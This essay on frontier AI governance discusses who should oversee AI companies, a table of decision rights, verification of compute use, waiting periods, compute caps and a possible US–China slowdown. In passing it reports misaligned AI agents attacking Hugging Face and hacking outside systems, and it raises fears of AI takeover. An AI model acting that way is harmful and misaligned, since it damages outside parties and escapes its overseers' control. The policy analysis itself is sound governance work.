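The accord's four layers could easily all miss the same problem. The internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee might all start from records from the company's monitoring software. If nobody runs that software on a test, they will have no records of the test to check. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was watching its own servers.

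Overseers can get independent information from employees who contact them directly, from records of computing power, or from companies that a model might attack. They can also choose their own tests. A company planning to spend more on oversight should ask what its existing checkers all rely on, and pay someone to use different sources or tests.

### A table of decision rights

It makes more sense to give most overseers the power to verify, and to reserve vetoes for steps that are hard to undo, than to give every overseer a veto over every step. If three bodies with vetoes each wrongly refuse 10% of safe steps, and their mistakes are independent, they will together block 27% of safe steps. Companies would then have a strong reason to redefine their work so that it needed no permission.

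The following table shows one workable division. "Evaluators" are outsiders embedded in the company, and the regulator's powers would need a new law.

| Decision | Research managers | Risk function | Board safety committee | Evaluators | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Propose | Advise | Veto | Verify the plan | Veto above a size set by law |
| Continue after a worrying test result | Decide, within the plan's limits | Emergency stop | Hears of every stop | Verify the result; emergency stop | Hears of serious cases |
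| Resume after an emergency stop | Propose | Advise | Veto | Verify the repair | Veto if outsiders were harmed |
| Begin internal use | Propose | Veto | Hears appeals | Verify the safeguards | Receives a report |
| Let the model help develop its successor | Propose | Advise | Veto | Verify that staff understand its work | Receives notice in advance |
| Release the model | Propose | Advise | Veto | Verify the risk report | Veto for dangers named in law |
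| Withdraw a released model | Decide | Advise | Can order it | Advise | Emergency stop, with court review |

Resuming work deserves its own row because OpenAI got that step wrong after the July outage. Under this arrangement, the research managers would have had to convince the board committee to let work resume, and an evaluator would have checked that the repair fixed the cause.

Letting evaluators stop work is the most debatable entry. They might be wrong, and a company would be less willing to invite people who could halt an expensive run. Limiting a stop to 48 hours, unless the board committee or the regulator extends it, would reduce these drawbacks. Evaluators would probably use the power rarely, for the same reason that nuclear inspectors leave shutdowns to the commission. But on a weekend, when the committee is hard to reach, an evaluator who has seen the logs may be the only outsider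 able to act in time.

Current practice falls far short of this. OpenAI's board committee has a clear veto only over releases, and no published agreement lets an embedded evaluator stop anything. The US government has intervened only over who could access a model, the last part of the table.

### Who should have the last word

Companies have the best claim to make everyday decisions, because their staff know the systems and can act within minutes. They have a weaker claim to the final decision on a serious risk. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Giving companies the final decision would also let a few executives decide how much danger everyone else has to accept.

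Independent experts can judge the evidence with less money at stake, but there are few of them, many know the people they are checking, and nobody elected them. An expert can estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but has no special authority to decide that this risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark call this a "democratic deficit" and therefore want governments to set the goals even when private regulators choose the methods.

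A government can claim to act for the public, and can compel a company to open its records or stop. But governments are slow to write rules and short of technical staff, and the industry may come to dominate the officials who regulate it. The events of June 2026 suggest an opposite danger, that a government will act very fast, in secret and against a company it already dislikes. Officials who can decide customer by customer who may use the most capable models might be tempted to use that power for purposes other than safety. This is a good argument for published criteria and review by judges, but not for leaving the power with the companies.

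Voters cannot read confidential test results or decide overnight whether to stop a training run. But they bear the risk, and they can help decide in advance how much of it is acceptable. A legislature could set limits for named dangers after public hearings, perhaps with advice from a citizens' panel chosen by lot. Experts would then check whether a model was within those limits, and a regulator could act when it was not. To judge whether the limits were in the right place, the public would also need to find out afterwards how often companies came close to a limit and who let them continue.

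## Whether oversight can make a pause or slowdown work

A company that stops work on a model, whether by choice or because an overseer orders it to, may lose its place to a competitor that carries on. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* named this pressure as the reason that neither companies nor countries slow down alone. The argument that oversight could relieve it has three premises:

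- competitors will slow down only if each can see that the others are doing the same;
- the facts that would show this, such as when a training run starts, how a company uses its computing power and which models its staff use, are visible only from inside;
- evaluators and reliable records can reveal these facts without giving away trade secrets.

If all three are true, no long slowdown can work without oversight during development. It does not follow that oversight would bring one about.

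### Would companies slow down if they could see one another?

A company can delay briefly without checking on its competitors. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model without any promise from them. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. A company in that position can give up weeks but not years, so the first premise is about right for any slowdown that lasts longer than a company's lead.

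The speed at which inspectors detect a broken promise to pause matters. Suppose a company with a 90-day lead halts its work, and a rival that promised to do the same secretly carries on, so the lead shrinks by a day every day. If inspectors report monthly, the company finds out with about 60 days of its lead left and can start again, but if they report quarterly, the lead is gone by the time it finds out. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would have used up most of such a lead.

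Seeing what competitors do would not make companies comply, though. A company that catches a competitor cheating might cheat too, and one that sees its competitors slowing down might be tempted to overtake them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei wants compulsory rules because he thinks a single defecting company could put the public at risk even if all the others were careful.

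### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can photograph a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, but they cannot tell whether the company is using them to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Most people have only Amodei's word that Anthropic's postponed run has not begun, though METR's embedded team could probably check.

Internal deployment is harder to follow, even for an insider. Suppose a company promises not to use its newest model for AI research. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would have to account for all the company's computing power to be sure none of it was running the model for that purpose. They would also have to check that staff were not getting the same help from the version sold to customers or from another company's model. The second premise seems sound.

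### Checking without giving away secrets

Larsen and Dean (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, propose one of the most concrete verification schemes. Under the plan in their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company's software would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, and with which model and data. The company would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. It would publish only the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

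In their example, a company uses about 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After a slowdown, it uses 20% and 51%, respectively. Competitors would learn little beyond a few percentages, although the auditor would see much more.

The sorting is difficult because some work makes a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but also restricts some safety research. A company could also hide jobs or mislabel them. In a longer version with the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method could not withstand the pressure to cheat in a real slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% limit could be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

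Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a measure that looks simpler. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had several drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback of limiting pre-training perplexity is that companies could manipulate the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and −log 0 is infinite, so its measured loss is infinite if a Z appears in the test. It could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice a trick this crude, but to catch a subtler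 one they might have to examine the company's training methods and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The third premise holds better for simple facts than for judgements about risk. An evaluator can confirm that no training run above an agreed size began in November, and this reveals nothing about how the company trains its models. METR's findings on research speed were much harder to publish because the evidence was sensitive.

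### Developers outside the agreement

All this assumes that the company is known and lets evaluators in. No publicly known agreement places American or Chinese evaluators in the other country's laboratories. Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not show either government whether the other's companies had started a training run.

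A secret project would have no evaluators. It would have trouble training a frontier model from scratch, because that takes many chips. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. But a secret project could start from a stolen model and improve it with far less computing power.

Open-weight models legally give everyone the same head start. Evaluators could watch the original developer, but not everyone who downloads the weights and continues training. An agreement that covered open-weight developers would have to limit what they publish as well as how fast they work. For now, verification could support a slowdown among a handful of American companies, but slowing everyone else would require other methods.

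### Amodei's three steps and five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that Amodei feared agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

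He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In November he added five principles for American legislation.

| Proposal | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: embedded evaluators | Outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access verify safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and the way companies train them | Anthropic, by its own promise; OpenAI made a similar one |
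| Step 2: democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No one |
| Step 3: global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | No one |
| Principle 1: risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents; evaluators or regulators see the sensitive details | No one |
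| Principle 2: testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models; government can block a release, a training run or internal use through a defined process | No one |
| Principle 3: embedded evaluators | The law requires every frontier company to give the access in step 1 | No one |
| Principle 4: speed limit | A company waits 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve future ones; an agency can lengthen the wait | No one; Anthropic is trying 14 days |
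| Principle 5: pacing | The law slows the advance of capabilities across the whole industry | No one; Anthropic has postponed one run |

Amodei says the first step is the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so he accepts much of the argument from verification. But a company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Some state laws already impose weaker versions of the first principle.

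The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei sees this as a spectrum that runs from models writing code for filtering data, which they have done for years, to models building their successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous. He would use a waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the two.

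The fifth principle is the vaguest. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Someone would have to decide which improvements were good enough, and METR was not confident that its own methods would reveal a high risk.

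Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### The argument over 2023

Amodei also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any significant way. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

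The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed that companies and governments use a pause to develop safety protocols and set up new regulators. This work does not require a model that can deceive people, and New York's slow start in staffing its AI oversight office suggests that it takes years.

Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned less from a pause in 2023 than they would now. The institute was right that governments needed to start early, but it is much less certain whether they would have used the time. The institute also conceded that six months was too short for its reforms.

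### Why six weeks become two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's postponement of pre-training would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

In the project's model, delaying a training run by weeks sets Anthropic's progress back by only days because its researchers keep working. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If researchers improve the methods between November and January, the delayed run will produce a better model than a November run would have, and Anthropic will soon be nearly where it would have been without the delay. It mainly loses the help that the new model would have given with research in the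 meantime. If that help were worth 6% of the research done in those six weeks, an invented figure, the loss would be 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days.

That is a fair answer to anyone who counts the delay as a six-week slowdown, but it does not show whether the delay made Anthropic safer. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of better security before a more powerful model exists could be worth having even if the model arrives almost on schedule. He has also said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

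A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model. Under Anthropic's version, which it calls an experiment, staff may not use a model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training if it advances the frontier. They may still use the previous best model, so even a long wait does not stop research. Suppose each new model would make research 25% faster. Staff could then do 60 days' work in 48, so a 60-day wait would delay research by 12 days. Ten such models would bring the total delay to 120 days.

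Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The table compares their results with the project's own.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
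| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

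Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the estimates come from one family of models, whose builders want stronger measures than Amodei does. Lifland says the uncertainty is high, and I would not put much weight on the difference between 126 days and four and a half months. But the waiting periods fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

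### Compute caps and deployment lags

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. The AI Futures Project, however, has offered definitions. A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use for capabilities research. A deployment lag lets a company use only models that have reached a certain age, such as six months, for AI research. A freeze bars a company from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research.

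elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a lag has more lasting effects. Both would need auditors who could account for nearly all of a company's computing power. But the auditors would not have to decide whether a model was safe, which makes either rule easier to check than Amodei's fifth principle.

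Almost every rule that pauses or slows development lets unused progress build up. If a company may not start a large training run but keeps improving its methods, it creates what Lifland calls a "software overhang". Once the rule ends, or the company breaks it, the next model can be a sudden jump in capability. Thieves could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. A cap reduces this problem by slowing research, but the company could quickly move its chips back to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean do not think a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to work on a more durable arrangement.

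### Does oversight make racing respectable?

Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which others copy its safety practices. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which practice persuaded them. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well, and its safety standards are still inadequate.

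Embedded evaluators could make the problem worse by giving a company something reassuring to tell the public while it continues development at full speed. This objection is strong as long as evaluators can only report. But Lifland, who would like AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, still supports embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments and compulsory testing.

### Agreements between competitors

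Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or delay products, and a good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other. Without such a law, each company could set its own limit, as Pachocki suggests, and let an auditor publish whether the company had kept to it. A court might still see this as a tacit agreement. It is legally safer for companies to agree to let inspectors in than to agree on how fast to work, so legal doubts are a poor reason to delay building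 the means of verification.

### Would slowing down help China?

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected calls for a slowdown two days before Amodei's September essay, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government took up Amodei's proposal. The usual worry about a slowdown is that China would catch up. To prevent this, Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres, better security, and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers).

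Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than a lead of a few months that China could erase overnight by theft. OpenAI has also lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release because it moved too hastily. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal.

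A rough calculation partly supports them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese laboratory uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, that equals about 19% of the American laboratory's total. A 15% cap would therefore leave the American laboratory with slightly less computing power for this research than its rival. If speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures imply, the American laboratory's research would be about 11% slower than its rival's. It would lose about 40 days of its lead in a year, which would leave most of a 6–12-month lead intact.

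The calculation no longer holds if China pools its chips in one project, export controls fail, or thieves take the best American model. Parrack discusses the first two possibilities, as well as the possibility that the US misjudges its lead. A moderate slowdown therefore looks feasible for a year or so, but not indefinitely without China's agreement.

### The case for a full halt

Some critics think a slower AI race would still lead to disaster. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who cannot see the edge should stop the car. In this analogy, Amodei's September essay seemed to propose braking from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström raised the second figure to 85.

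The AI Futures Project wants a pause too, but with a plan for ending it. The US would halt AI research and development to buy time and show China that it was serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If China was still determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

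Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. Leicht adds that a country that pauses might resume in a worse position than before.

The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If a year or two of careful work is enough, as Amodei hopes, the US might finish it before China catches up. Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case no American lead is long enough and an agreement with China is probably necessary.

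A complete halt would be the easiest rule to verify at a known site, because inspectors would only have to check that the chips were off. But few people want to switch off the models that customers already use. If companies kept serving customers and stopped only their research, inspectors would have to find out what each chip was doing.
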